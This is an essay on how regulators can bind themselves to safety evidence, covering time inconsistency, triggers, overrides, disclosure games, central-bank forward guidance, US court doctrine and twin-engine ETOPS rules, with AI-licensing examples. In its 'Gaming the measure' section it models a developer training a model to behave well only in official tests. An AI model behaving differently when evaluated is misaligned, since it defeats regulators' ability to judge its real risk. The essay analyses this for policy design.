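# How regulators can keep discretion and still bind themselves to safety evidence

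## Why a promise to follow the evidence is hard to keep

Regulators often have to license a product before anyone knows how safe it is. A common solution is to allow the product onto the market, keep testing it, and promise to withdraw permission if the tests show that it is unsafe. Suppose tests show this about a new machine five years after it was licensed. By then the maker employs several thousand people, investors have lent money against future sales, and customers have organized their working day around the machine. The regulator still has the legal power to withdraw permission, but doing so would hurt all of these people, which gives it plenty of reasons to ask for another round of tests instead.

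The problem is how an institution can keep the power to judge each case and still commit in advance to letting measured results change its decisions. It comes up in decisions about aircraft, medicines, fish quotas and, more recently, AI. AI developers now publish what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls if-then commitments. For example, a developer may commit to adding specified safeguards if tests find that a model can meaningfully help novices make weapons of mass destruction.

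### Discretion, rules and commitments

Discretion is the authority to decide each case on its merits. *An Essay on Discretion* (Christie, 1986) quotes a definition by the legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis, who counted inaction among the choices open to an official with discretion. Inaction matters here because it is the easiest way to break a promise about evidence. A rule, by contrast, settles the outcome beforehand, so nothing is left to decide once the facts are known. A commitment is an arrangement made now that makes a later departure impossible, damaging to the institution, or visible. It is credible to the degree that other people expect the institution to keep it.

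Christie also describes the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's distinction between strong and weak discretion. An official has strong discretion when no standard from above binds the choice, and weak discretion when a standard does bind it but takes judgement to apply. A regulator that commits itself to evidence gives up some of its strong discretion and keeps its weak discretion.

Such a promise is fragile because of time inconsistency, which means that the policy that is best to announce is no longer the one the decision-maker prefers when the time comes to act. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, explained this with houses on a flood plain. A government would rather have no houses there, so it says that it will not build dams or levees to protect them. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But they can predict that once enough houses stand on the plain,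 protecting them will be sensible. So they build there, and army engineers then build the levees.

At each moment, the government chooses the best action for its current situation, considering the whole future. The problem, in Kydland and Prescott's account, is that nothing makes a later policymaker consider how people's expectations of its choice affected what they did earlier. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2004) on the two economists' award explains that this problem can arise without bad motives. It also describes a government that promises a tax cut for investment and withdraws it once investors have spent their money.

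The same problem arises with the licensed machine. Before the maker has designed it, the threat of withdrawal gives the maker a reason to spend on safety. Once the machines are in use, the threat can no longer improve that design, and the regulator has to face the consequences of carrying it out. A maker that expects this may well spend less on safety and more on sales, because every new customer makes withdrawal more painful.

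### Judgement alone, or a number alone

A regulator with only discretion tends to wait. *Regulation of Emerging Risks* (Wansley 2016) describes how this happens in the United States. An agency that wants to restrict a new technology must generally publish a proposal, answer comments, show that the benefits justify the costs, and defend its reasoning in court. Every step requires facts that nobody has yet, so the agency postpones acting. Meanwhile, the firms behind the technology hire staff, form a trade association and get to know officials.

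Users can be as big an obstacle to regulation as lobbyists. Wansley imagines that mobile phones did cause cancer, though the evidence he cites indicates they do not. The United States had about 5.3 million subscribers in 1990, and a restriction in those years would probably have been politically possible. Today it would meet public opposition even if no company lobbied against it. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, called this the "dilemma of control". Nobody can predict a technology's social effects early on, and by the time they show, society depends on it too much to control it easily. *Regulatory Actions Under Adjustment Costs and the Resolution of Scientific Uncertainty* presents a formal model of food regulators with a similar result, in which adjustment costs lead regulators to keep old decisions despite new signals. The current dispute over whether governments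 should wait for firmer evidence before restricting AI is partly about this timing problem.

Wansley concedes that he cannot prove the pattern in the abstract. He bases it on the histories of fracking and e-cigarettes, and calls his evidence on self-driving cars only suggestive. He also grants that waiting can produce better rules, and that a majority's attachment to a product is at least plausibly a reason to leave it alone. That attachment is a fair objection to banning popular products, but a weaker excuse for a regulator that promised to act on test results, since the regulator could have said at the start that popularity would count too.

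Writing a fixed number into law would remove the regulator's judgement, but the limit could become outdated as evidence improves. The history of lead, recounted in *Cost-Benefit Analysis as a Commitment Device* (Wansley, 2015), illustrates this risk. In 1966 a public relations firm for the leaded-petrol industry told the US Senate that the existing standard of 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood was sufficient, and that only lead workers needed protecting. In 1991 the Centers for Disease Control cut the level it treated as elevated in children from 30 micrograms to 10, and later studies suggested harm below 10. A legal limit fixed according to the knowledge of the 1960s would have permitted poisoning for decades.

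In AI regulation, a numerical threshold can be easy to enforce for reasons that have little to do with danger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes that AI-specific thresholds had mostly been based on the computation used to train a model, and warns that thresholds become locked in unless regulators can readily update them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) discusses a cap on the computation used to run a model before it complies with the rules. Such a cap would be harder to game than a looser standard, but may not track the risk directly.

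Wansley's 2015 article proposes a middle option in which an agency issuing a rule would also name the stricter rule it expects to adopt next. The agency would promise to reopen the matter once someone credibly shows that the stricter rule has become worth its cost. With lead, a firm with a good unleaded fuel to sell might have shown this. The agency would then have to take the stricter rule as its proposal and its old estimates as presumptions, but it could still keep the existing rule, or even loosen it, if the new facts supported doing so. Wansley expects the agency to adopt the stricter rule in most cases, but the promise only binds it to reconsider the question from a starting point it chose earlier.

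### The six parts of a commitment to evidence

How firmly a promise binds depends on details that a general announcement can easily leave out. Suppose a lifting machine had one dangerous failure per 10,000 hours of operation in the maker's trials, and the regulator licenses it on the terms below.

| Part | What it settles | Terms for the lifting machine |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | What counts as the evidence | Dangerous failures per 10,000 operating hours, each quarter |
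| Who measures | Who collects and interprets the results | Government inspectors, from the machines' own logs |
| Trigger | The measured value, fixed in advance, at which a stated response is due | Three failures per 10,000 hours |
| Response | What the regulator then does | Suspends the licence within 14 days, until the maker proves a repair |
| Default | What happens if nobody acts or the evidence does not arrive | The licence lapses 30 days after a missed report |
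| Override | A stated way to depart from the promised response, usually at some cost to whoever uses it | The agency's head may extend the licence once, for 90 days, by publishing signed reasons |

The measure itself is hard to get right. The maker can game it by logging jammed cables as "planned stops", which lowers the failure rate but leaves the machine just as dangerous. Chance can also mislead the regulator. Suppose the machines together run 20,000 hours in a quarter, the trial rate predicts two failures in that time, and the trigger is six. If failures are independent, chance alone will produce six or more in about 1.7% of quarters. With only 5,000 hours of running, the trigger drops to two failures, and a machine as safe as promised will reach it in about 9% of quarters. Real deterioration can also go unnoticed. If the true rate triples, machines running 20,000 hours will still record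 fewer than six failures in about 45% of quarters. A regulator that has not set the minimum running time in advance can dismiss an awkward count as noise.

It therefore matters who does the counting. American air-crash investigators worked inside the Department of Transportation until 1975. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) report in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* that Congress made the investigators independent after cargo doors failed in flight on some DC-10 airliners in 1974 and critics charged that the aviation regulator, among others, had resisted the investigators' recommendations. Even when measurement moves outside the regulator, somebody still has to design the monitoring and pay for it. In *Decision-making Triggers in Adaptive Management*, a study of eight American land and wildlife cases, Nie and Schultz (2011) recommend settling those responsibilities at the outset.

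Nie and Schultz describe a trigger as "if this, then what", and in several of their cases either the "if" or the "what" was vague. The best-known example they discuss is a federal land-use plan under which officials would monitor off-road driving and close areas "if warranted". The US Supreme Court held in 2004 that this was not a binding commitment. The plan set no date for closure and no measured value that would require it. Nie and Schultz also suggest grading triggers like traffic lights, with a yellow level that calls for more caution well before the red one. On the lifting machine's licence, a yellow level of two failures per 10,000 hours might mean monthly inspections. A graded response is easier to carry out, which ought to make the promise more believable.

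Who gains from delay depends on what happens to the licence when a report is late. A maker that expects bad figures has good reason to delay the report if its licence remains valid in the meantime. If the licence lapses instead, the maker will press the inspectors for the report. Nie and Schultz find that American courts have been more willing to enforce monitoring when an agency must do it before taking another action it wants to take. Environmental groups won a case in which officials had approved grazing leases without first doing the monitoring that their own plan required.

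Wansley's remedy for emerging risks also relies on a default. The agency would halt general use of a technology while it ran experiments, and when the experiments ended it would have to write a rule or lift the halt. He does not recommend this for every risk, because some harms take decades to appear and randomised experiments with catastrophic risks may be neither feasible nor ethical.

Regulators meet cases that nobody foresaw, such as a hospital that has no other way to move its patients. A signed override lets them depart from the promise in such a case and leaves a record with a name on it, though it may look like a gap in the promise. An institution with no stated way to depart from its promise may simply rewrite it. Zhu (2026) found in *Silent Revision* that 75% of the traced changes to commitments in AI developers' safety frameworks weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, and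 that the developers' own accounts failed to identify 64% of material changes on a strict reading, or 30% on a lenient one.

### Evidence-based policy and automatic rules

Under "evidence-based policy", regulators usually promise to consult evidence without stating what will follow from it. McCray and colleagues looked for American programmes that go further. They collected 32 federal initiatives, mostly in health, safety and the environment, that reportedly reviewed existing rules. Only five had both a prior commitment to reconsider a policy and an organised effort to gather new facts for that review. These covered air pollution, aircraft safety, drug safety, and human and animal nutrition.

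Six of the rejected cases were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that anyone had carried out any of these reviews. Others were examples of what they call "learning without changing". The highway safety agency, for instance, produced a series of studies of how its rules had performed, but its staff knew of no rule that the agency had adjusted as a result. The survey was informal and may have missed programmes, so its count of five is best read as "few".

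Even the strongest of the five binds only in part. Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency to review its main air-quality standards every five years, but let the agency's head decide the limits. The agency fell behind, and began several reviews only after lawsuits and court orders. Still, it had changed its standard for fine particles and soot three times since 1980, as research showed that smaller particles did more of the harm.

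Agencies have respectable reasons to avoid going further. Officials told McCray and colleagues that their budgets barely covered new rules. The researchers add that firms may be reluctant to comply with a rule the agency might soon soften, and that reversals can make an agency look weak. A recent American proposal, the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Evidence-First Regulation* (2026), would have agencies write down, when they issue a rule, what they need to learn and when they will review the rule, but its review points are explicitly nonbinding. It usefully criticizes the air-quality reviews for following a calendar rather than responding to conditions. Under a fixed schedule, officials can return to a question years after the accident that should have prompted a review.

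An automatic rule leaves too little discretion. Suppose a lock inside every lifting machine cut the power when the fleet reached its sixth failure of the quarter. This would remove time inconsistency, because nobody could be talked out of the shutdown. But the lock would cut the power whether the failures came from a worn cable or a run of careless operators, and it would strand the hospital's patients. A commitment to evidence leaves the decision to a person. Unlike evidence-based policy, which requires only that the person has read the report, it makes them either act after a bad result or openly refuse, and refusing has consequences.

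### Four ways to bind

Institutions that want to tie themselves to evidence mostly use four devices, alone or together. Under a licence condition, the regulator grants, widens, narrows or withdraws permission according to test results; *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) models one as a schedule that sets the highest price a provider may charge according to the evidence. A trigger states what response will follow from a given measured value. An expiry date, or sunset clause, ends a law or power on a set day unless someone renews it. When criteria are registered in advance, testers write down the measures, thresholds and methods of analysis before they know the results, so they can't pick a more lenient test afterwards.

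None of these devices supplies all six parts by itself. An expiry date is a strong default but may come with no measure, and registered criteria can fix the measure and the trigger but leave everyone free to ignore the result. The following sections use the six parts to compare regimes, from twin-engine airliners to frontier AI, that combine the devices in different ways.

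## What economics and law say about binding discretion

Economists worked out much of the theory of binding promises while studying inflation. A central bank that creates more inflation than people expect can raise employment for a while, because workers and firms have already agreed wages expecting steadier prices. But people learn to expect the extra inflation, and then the bank is left with higher inflation and no gain in employment. A regulator that has threatened to withdraw a licence faces the same problem, which economists call time inconsistency.

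### Temptation and reputation

Kydland and Prescott analyzed the problem with a two-period model. A government that waits until the second period to choose its policy leaves a term out of its calculation. That term is the product of two effects: how much the later policy changes what people do beforehand, and how much society gains or loses from that change. If either effect is zero, discretion does no harm. A regulator can use this to test whether it needs to bind itself at all. A promise adds nothing if the maker cannot alter the risk or would have reduced it anyway.

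Patents show that governments can accept promises that limit their later choices. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everybody copy it. Kydland and Prescott point out that few people would seriously propose this, and economists ask instead how long a patent should last. In monetary policy, by contrast, the standard advice in 1977 was to do whatever looked best at the time.

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, measured the temptation to break a promise. In their model, society's loss in each period is (a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ), where π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, a is how much inflation hurts, and b is how much a surprise helps. A policymaker who takes expectations as given chooses inflation of b/a. People foresee this, so the inflation brings no benefit and society loses b²/(2a). A binding rule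 of zero inflation reduces the loss to zero. Breaking the rule while people trust it would reduce the loss by a further b²/(2a), but this works only as long as they can be fooled.

Fear of losing that trust might keep the policymaker honest. Barro and Gordon suppose that after one episode of cheating, people expect discretionary inflation for one period and then trust again. The policymaker loses b²/(2a) in that period, exactly what cheating gained, but discounts the loss because it comes later. The punishment is therefore always too small to protect a promise of zero inflation, although it can protect a weaker promise. If discretion would produce 10% inflation and the policymaker gives the next period 90% of the weight of this one, the lowest inflation rate the policymaker can credibly promise in their model is about 0.5%. If the next period gets only half the weight, the lowest credible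 rate is about 3.3%.

The threat of losing trust probably constrains regulators less than central banks. A central bank sets interest rates several times a year, but a licensing official may face only one decision of that size in a career, and may have left by the time anyone stops trusting the agency. A longer loss of trust after a broken promise would support stricter promises, but only if people remember that the promise was broken.

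### A rule that somebody can break at a price

One way to bind discretion is to give the decision to someone whose priorities differ from society's. In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, Rogoff (1985) showed that society can gain by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. But this banker does too little for employment when a large shock hits the economy.

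Susanne Lohmann's 1992 article *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* added an override. The government appoints the strict banker but can dismiss them if it accepts a penalty. In ordinary times the penalty outweighs the benefit of dismissal. In an extreme shock it would not, and the banker, knowing this, supports employment without the government having to use the override.

Eijffinger and Hoeberichts (1998), in *The trade off between central bank independence and conservativeness*, concluded from a related model that society needs more commitment when surprise inflation is more tempting, and less when the economy suffers larger unpredictable shocks. Their evidence is thin, since only one of the four factors they tested across nineteen industrial countries had a statistically significant effect. Orphanides (1999) likewise found that if the flexibility of discretion has some benefit, a rule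 is best only in certain circumstances.

The same trade-off arises in safety decisions. Suppose an official decides whether a developer may release a new AI model. Release is worth 10 to society and serious harm would be a loss of 100, so release is right when the chance of harm is below 0.1. By the time of the decision, though, customers are waiting and a minister has praised the model in a speech, so the official treats release as worth 30 and will accept a risk of up to 0.3. The model's risk is now 0.25, and the developer could spend 4 to reduce it to 0.05.

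Under discretion, the developer expects approval at 0.25, so it doesn't spend the 4, and society gets 10 − 25 = −15. Under a firm rule that forbids release above 0.1, the developer spends the 4 if release is worth more than that to the company, and society gets 10 − 5 − 4 = 1.

In an emergency, such as an epidemic that the model could help contain, release is worth 60 and there is no time to reduce the risk. Releasing the model would give society 60 − 25 = 35, which society forgoes under the firm rule. A third arrangement keeps the rule but lets the official override it at a cost of 10.

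| Arrangement | Ordinary case | Emergency | Average if a share e of cases are emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion | −15 | 35 | −15 + 50e |
| Firm rule | 1 | 0 | 1 − e |
| Rule with override | 1 | 25 | 1 + 24e |

The firm rule beats discretion when emergencies make up less than about 31% of cases (16/51). The rule with an override beats discretion up to about 62% (16/26), and it beats the firm rule whenever emergencies occur at all. Above 62%, discretion is best for society because the developer has no time to make anything safer in most cases, so a promise would do little to change its behaviour.

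The penalty for an override has to fall within a range. In an ordinary case, the pressured official sees a gain of 30 − 25 = 5 from approving the risky model, so a penalty below 5 would not deter them. A penalty above 35 would prevent overrides even in an emergency. A penalty of 10 works here, but if the pressure grew until the official valued release at 40, they would find it worthwhile to override every time. The developer would then stop spending on safety, and society would get 10 − 25 − 10 = −25 in ordinary cases, which is worse than having no rule.

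The 62% figure depends on the 10 being a loss to society, such as a delay or an expensive hearing. If the burden falls only on the official, who has to sign public reasons and answer hostile questions about them, society keeps the full 35 in an emergency, and the override beats discretion unless every case is an emergency. An agency should therefore look for quick overrides that are uncomfortable only for the person using them. The American nuclear regulator's recorded departures are a practical attempt at this.

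The official in this example gives way to pressure, but commitment would help even if the pressure reflected real benefits. Suppose release really is worth 30. Approving the model at a risk of 0.25 is then sensible when the official decides, and gives society 5, but a rule that made the developer spend the 4 beforehand would have given 30 − 5 − 4 = 21.

### When one side chooses what evidence to show

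So far we have assumed that the official knows the risk. In practice, the developer often holds the test results and chooses which to show. Economists model this situation as a disclosure game, and they find that under some conditions the decision-maker gains nothing from committing in advance.

Glazer and Rubinstein (2006), in *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, consider a listener who must accept or reject a speaker's request. In one of their examples, five independent facts are each equally likely to support the speaker or not, and the listener wants to accept only if at least three do. The speaker has time to present two. If the listener accepts any two supporting facts, the decision is wrong in 10 of the 32 possible cases. The listener does better by dividing the facts into a group of three and a group of two, and accepting only if both supporting facts come from the same group.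 A speaker with at least three supporting facts always has such a pair, and the number of wrong decisions falls to 4. The listener has no reason to abandon this rule after hearing the speaker. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that this is true of every best rule in their model when the number of possible situations is finite.

Hart, Kremer and Perry (2016), in *Evidence Games*, reach a similar result when the decision is an amount on a continuous scale. A dean wants to pay each professor what the professor is worth. Half of professors have no evidence of their value and are worth 60 on average. A quarter have good news and are worth 90, and a quarter have bad news and are worth 30. Those with good news show it and get 90. Those with bad news keep quiet, and the dean can't tell them from those with no evidence, so the dean pays both groups 50, their average value. The dean's best policy is the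 same even if the dean can commit to salaries in advance, because drawing out the bad news would require paying more for it than for silence, and so paying the least valuable professors more than better ones.

This result depends on several conditions. The professor can hide evidence but can't forge it, always wants more money, and tells the whole truth when doing so loses nothing. The dean's payoff is highest at one "right" salary for each type of professor, and the dean values each outcome the same way when announcing the policy as when paying. That last condition fails when an official's aims shift. The official in the release example values release at 10 when making the rule and at 30 when applying it, so the result gives no reason to think the rule is unnecessary there.

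The example also breaks another condition, because the developer can change the risk, whereas the professor's value is fixed before the game begins. *Costly Evidence and the Value of Commitment* (Preusser, 2022) lets the applicant influence quality at a cost, and finds that commitment then has value even if the decision-maker's aims never change. The best policy rejects some proposals that would be worth accepting. If the developer could choose any level of risk, it would respond to a limit of 0.1 by choosing 0.1, where the expected harm cancels the whole benefit of release. A limit of 0.06 would leave society some net benefit, but only if the official really would refuse a model at 0.08, even though it would be worth releasing at that point.

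More options can also make commitment valuable. Glazer and Rubinstein give a counterexample with three actions, which fits a regulator that can license a product freely, license it with restrictions, or refuse it. Suppose 40% of products are safe and 60% have a flaw that calls for restrictions. Makers of flawed products can reveal the flaw or stay silent, while makers of safe products have nothing to reveal. If the regulator commits to refusing everyone who stays silent, makers of flawed products will reveal the flaw and accept restrictions. But the regulator then knows that the silent makers have safe products and wants to license them. If makers foresee this, they stop revealing flaws. In the example, the regulator's expected payoff is 0.6 with commitment and 0.2 without it. Sher (2011) later traced the original result to the shape of the listener's preferences rather than to the number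 of options, in *Credibility and determinism in a game of persuasion*.

A regulator sometimes gains more by collecting evidence itself than by making any commitment about how it will respond to the evidence it is given. Jiang (2020), in *Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Evidence Games*, describes an aircraft maker that can hide test-flight failures from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A design is equally likely to be good or bad, and two-thirds of bad designs produce a visible failure. The FAA gains 1 from approving a good design and loses 2 from approving a bad one. Because a maker that reports no failure may be hiding one, the FAA rejects every design and gets 0. Committing to a different response wouldn't help, since any leniency towards makers that report no failures would also benefit those hiding them. But if inspectors saw every test flight, the FAA could approve the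 designs with no failures and expect a gain of 1/6.

These models assume that people calculate without emotion. Osun and Ozbay, in another paper titled *Evidence Games*, ran an experiment in which commitment did change the outcome, which they attribute to people's dislike of lying. Companies may be less averse to lying than individual volunteers, so the experiment is a weak guide to how a developer would behave.

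### Gaming the measure

A firm rule also gives the developer a reason to improve the test score without making the model safer. In the ordinary release case, suppose the developer can train the model, at a cost of 1, to behave well only in the official's tests. The measured risk falls to 0.05, but the real risk stays at 0.25. Gaming the test costs less than making the model safe and earns the same approval, so the developer games it. Society then gets 10 − 25 − 1 = −16, slightly worse than under discretion, while a complete ban would give 0. If only some developers game the test, the rule does better than a ban only when they are fewer than one in seventeen.

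Gaming saves this developer 3, so the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty must exceed 3 to deter it. If spot checks catch one case in ten, the penalty must exceed 30, which is three times what the release is worth to society.

Parties can sometimes game a rule without hiding any misconduct, because its wording permits what they do. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, gives the example of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which banned placing nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union built a system that put missiles on an orbital path but brought them down before they completed a circuit, so they never counted as being in orbit. The Soviet Union agreed to a better-worded ban in 1979.

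A measure can also fail without any such manoeuvre. The same article describes a 1992 law in which the US Congress required royalties on digital music recorders, expecting digital tape to become the standard. The law's definition of a digital recording left out computer hard drives. When MP3 players arrived, a court held that the law did not cover an early model because it copied music from a computer. The article recommends using fewer stand-in measures, reviewing rules often and writing each rule's purpose into its text. A written purpose helps officials resist evasion, but it also restores some of the discretion the rule removed.

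*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* shows that a provider could pass some rules by combining models that each fail them. Suppose a rule says that a model's error rates for men and women may differ by no more than 5 percentage points. One model's error rate is 10 points higher for women and another's is 10 points higher for men, so both fail. A provider that sends half its users to each can report an average difference of zero and pass, although every user still gets a biased model. The paper proves that a licensing scheme can keep out all the failing providers and admit all the compliant ones only if no mixture of failing models passes and a technical condition on borderline cases holds. A regulator can check whether such a mixture would pass before it publishes a threshold.

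### Two central banks and the unemployment rate

Central banks tried numerical promises after the financial crisis of 2008. Interest rates were already close to zero, and the banks wanted borrowers to believe that rates would stay low well into the recovery. The time inconsistency was the reverse of Barro and Gordon's, because once the recovery came, a central bank might prefer to raise rates earlier than it had promised.

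In August 2013 the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee announced that it did not intend to raise its interest rate from 0.5% at least until unemployment, then 7.8%, had fallen to 7%. The Office for National Statistics, which is separate from the Bank, measured unemployment. The guidance would lapse if the committee thought inflation more likely than not to be at least 2.5% in 18 to 24 months' time, or if people's medium-term expectations of inflation were no longer well anchored. It would also lapse if the Bank's Financial Policy Committee judged that low rates threatened financial stability in a way that regulators could not contain. The Monetary Policy Committee had promised only to reconsider the rate once unemployment reached 7%, and Mark Carney, the governor, stressed that a rise would not follow automatically.

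The Bank expected unemployment to stay above 7% until the middle of 2016 or later, but it had already fallen to 7.1% in the three months to November 2013. In February 2014 the committee replaced the threshold with a broader judgement about spare capacity in the economy, and said that any interest rate rises would be gradual. It kept the rate at 0.5% until August 2016, then cut it.

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, had gone first, in December 2012. It said it expected to keep rates near zero at least as long as unemployment stayed above 6.5%, provided it projected inflation of no more than 2.5% one to two years ahead and longer-term inflation expectations remained steady. Unemployment was then a little under 8%, and the Fed described the thresholds as consistent with its earlier plan to hold rates down until at least mid-2015. A year later it added that rates would probably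 stay low "well past" the time unemployment fell below 6.5%. In March 2014, with unemployment at 6.7%, it dropped the unemployment threshold. Narayana Kocherlakota, a member of its committee, dissented, arguing that the new wording made the Fed's commitment to bring inflation back up to target less credible. The Fed first raised rates in December 2015, when unemployment was about 5%.

Neither bank broke its promise, but this is only mild evidence that such promises hold. Inflation was close to target or below it, so both banks wanted low rates anyway and the temptation to break the promise, which the theory describes, hardly arose. Unemployment, however, failed as their measure of spare capacity. In Britain it fell quickly because firms hired many people while output per worker stayed weak, and in the United States it fell partly because people stopped looking for work. The banks had written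 exceptions for inflation and financial risk, but none for the chance that unemployment would stop being a good guide. They had to improvise, and each dropped its threshold just before unemployment reached it. A regulator with a safety threshold could avoid this by stating beforehand what it will do if the measure stops tracking the danger.

### What American courts enforce

A central bank that rewrites its guidance has to answer to financial markets and the press, but an American agency that ignores its own rules may also have to defend itself in court. The leading case, *Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954), concerned Joseph Accardi, an Italian whom the government wanted to deport. The Attorney General's own regulations required the Board of Immigration Appeals to use its judgement in deciding whether to suspend a deportation. Accardi alleged that the Attorney General had already circulated a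 list of "unsavory characters" to be deported that included him. The Supreme Court held that as long as the regulations remained in force, the Attorney General could not dictate the board's decision.

Accardi won only a hearing on whether the board had decided his case independently. A trial judge found that it had, and in 1955 the Supreme Court accepted that finding. Under the Accardi doctrine, an agency must follow the process it has promised, but no particular result is guaranteed. The agency is also bound only while the regulation is in force. In *United States v. Nixon* (1974), the Court enforced a regulation that gave the Watergate special prosecutor independence, but noted that the Attorney General could have revoked it.

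Revoking a rule also burdens an agency, though, because it must give reasons. In 1981 the American highway safety agency revoked a rule that required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. It had expected manufacturers to install airbags in about 60% of cars, but they planned to fit automatic belts in about 99%. Passengers could detach most of these belts and leave them unfastened, so the agency doubted that the rule would save many lives. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that an agency must justify repealing a rule by the same standard as adopting one, with a rational connection between the facts and the choice. The repeal failed that standard partly because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone.

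In its next rule, in 1984, the Transportation Department phased in automatic protection but promised to drop the requirement if states containing two-thirds of the population passed adequate seat-belt laws by April 1989. The states did not meet that threshold, so the requirement stayed.

The Court refined the duty to give reasons in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009). An agency that changes its policy must acknowledge the change and give good reasons, but it need not prove that the new policy is better. It owes a fuller explanation if the new policy contradicts its earlier findings of fact or if people have seriously relied on the old one. An agency that wants to bind its successors therefore has a reason to record the evidence behind a threshold in detail, since successors who contradict those findings will have to explain why. Reliance can also work against safety, because a developer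 that has built a business around a licence can demand a fuller explanation.

Courts offer much less help when an agency does nothing. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review a decision not to enforce the law, unless Congress has given them a standard to apply. A regulator that sees a bad result and does nothing may never have to defend itself, which is why a default that takes effect without an official decision matters so much. In some fields, courts have little power even when an agency acts. Congress has exempted export controls, for example, from most of the ordinary judicial review of agency decisions.

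In *Agency Self-Regulation* (2009), the legal scholar Elizabeth Magill examines why agencies limit their own discretion when nobody has asked them to. One reason she gives is that an agency's leaders use binding rules to control their staff, who make thousands of decisions that the leaders never see. Agencies also need outsiders to trust them. A company may not spend money on meeting a safety standard if it thinks the next official will ignore the standard, and a rule that a court will enforce gives the company some protection. The agency can choose how much protection to give, because it can usually rewrite informal guidance within weeks, while undoing a formal regulation generally takes the same slow procedure as issuing one.

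## Long flights by twin-engine airliners: permission that widens with measured reliability

One of the most successful schemes for tying permission to evidence lets twin-engine airliners fly further from the nearest airport as their engines prove more reliable. American regulators ran it through informal guidance for more than twenty years. The FAA turned most of it into formal regulation only in 2007, after Boeing and Airbus had built several aircraft types around it.

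In 1953, regulators barred airlines from flying two-engine aircraft on any route with a point more than 60 minutes from an adequate airport, measured at cruising speed on one engine. Engines were unreliable enough at the time to justify this limit, which was later relaxed. *Engines Turn or Passengers Swim* (DeSantis, 2013) reports that in 1952 a piston engine failed about once every 4,000 flight hours, and that a fleet of 200 aircraft would have a double failure on average every sixteen years.

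Jet engines failed far less often, and in the 1960s the FAA exempted three-engine jets from the limit. When Boeing asked for the same exemption for twins in 1980, the agency's head, Lynn Helms, said it would be "a cold day in hell" before he allowed it. Helms later explained that he worried less about the engines than about whether one engine could keep the aircraft flying while also powering its electrical, hydraulic and de-icing systems. Boeing added another generator and better fire suppression in the hold, and the FAA relented. In February 1985 a TWA Boeing 767 flew from Boston to Paris on a route that took it up to 75 minutes from an airport. The FAA published criteria for 120 minutes that June and for 180 minutes in December 1988, under the name ETOPS, then short for extended-range operations with two-engine airplanes.

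### Two approvals and one number

An airline needs two approvals before it can fly these routes. The manufacturer obtains the first, for a particular combination of aircraft and engine. According to the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), the aircraft must have at least three independent generators, and its fire suppression must last for the longest permitted diversion plus 15 minutes. The combination should also have run for at least 250,000 engine hours in ordinary service. The FAA examines the engine shutdowns during those hours and lists the fixes that every ETOPS aircraft of the type must have.

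The second approval covers the airline's own maintenance, flight planning and crew training. Under the 1988 guidance, an airline normally had to operate the combination for a year before it could fly 120 minutes from an airport, and then for another year at 120 minutes before it could fly 180.

The main measure is the in-flight shutdown rate, the number of times an engine stopped in the air over the past twelve months divided by the total hours that all engines ran. For the manufacturer's approval, the count covers the worldwide fleet of that airframe-engine combination, including aircraft that always fly near airports. A new type can therefore build up its record on routes where an engine failure is seldom dangerous.

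The highest acceptable rate falls as the permitted diversion gets longer. The table shows what these rates imply for a ten-hour flight if the two engines fail independently. It uses 330 minutes as an example of an approval beyond 180 minutes.

| Longest diversion | Highest rate per 1,000 engine hours | Chance of losing one engine | Chance of then losing the other | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
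| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 10 in 100 million |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.00006 | 2.4 in 100 million |
| 330 minutes | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.000055 | 1.1 in 100 million |

In the second row, two engines running for ten hours accumulate 20 engine hours, so the chance of a shutdown is 20 × 0.00002, or 0.0004. The surviving engine then has to run for three hours, and its chance of shutting down is 3 × 0.00002, or 0.00006. Multiplying the two gives 2.4 in 100 million, or about one flight in 42 million. This figure somewhat overstates the risk, because part of any flight takes place close to an airport. The shutdown rate enters the calculation twice, so halving it cuts the risk to a quarter, whereas doubling the diversion time only doubles the risk. A modest gain in reliability can therefore justify a much longer diversion.

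Regulators disagreed about how closely the allowed engine shutdown rate should follow diversion time. European authorities preferred a sliding scale, from 0.014 for a three-hour diversion down to 0.01 for ten hours. The FAA chose a flat 0.01 for almost all diversion times beyond 180 minutes, reasoning that at this rate independent engine failures matter less than other hazards. It made an exception for the North Pacific, where airlines may extend the 180-minute limit to 207 minutes when the usual alternate airports are unavailable. The FAA kept the 0.02 rate there despite European objections.

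Headwinds can also make a diversion exceed its limit in minutes, however reliable the engines are. In 1987, FAA-commissioned researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology pointed out that the planned diversion time assumed still air. A strong headwind could lengthen a 120-minute diversion by 20% or more, while the fire suppression might last only a few minutes beyond 120. According to DeSantis, the FAA at first refused to give this report to the pilots' union and released it a year later.

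### When one cause stops both engines

The calculation holds only if the engines fail independently. Suppose that one in every 1,000 engine failures has a cause that also stops the other engine. The chance of losing both on the ten-hour flight then rises to about 4 in 10 million, some 17 times the figure in the table. Improving the engines would barely reduce that chance unless it also removed the shared causes.

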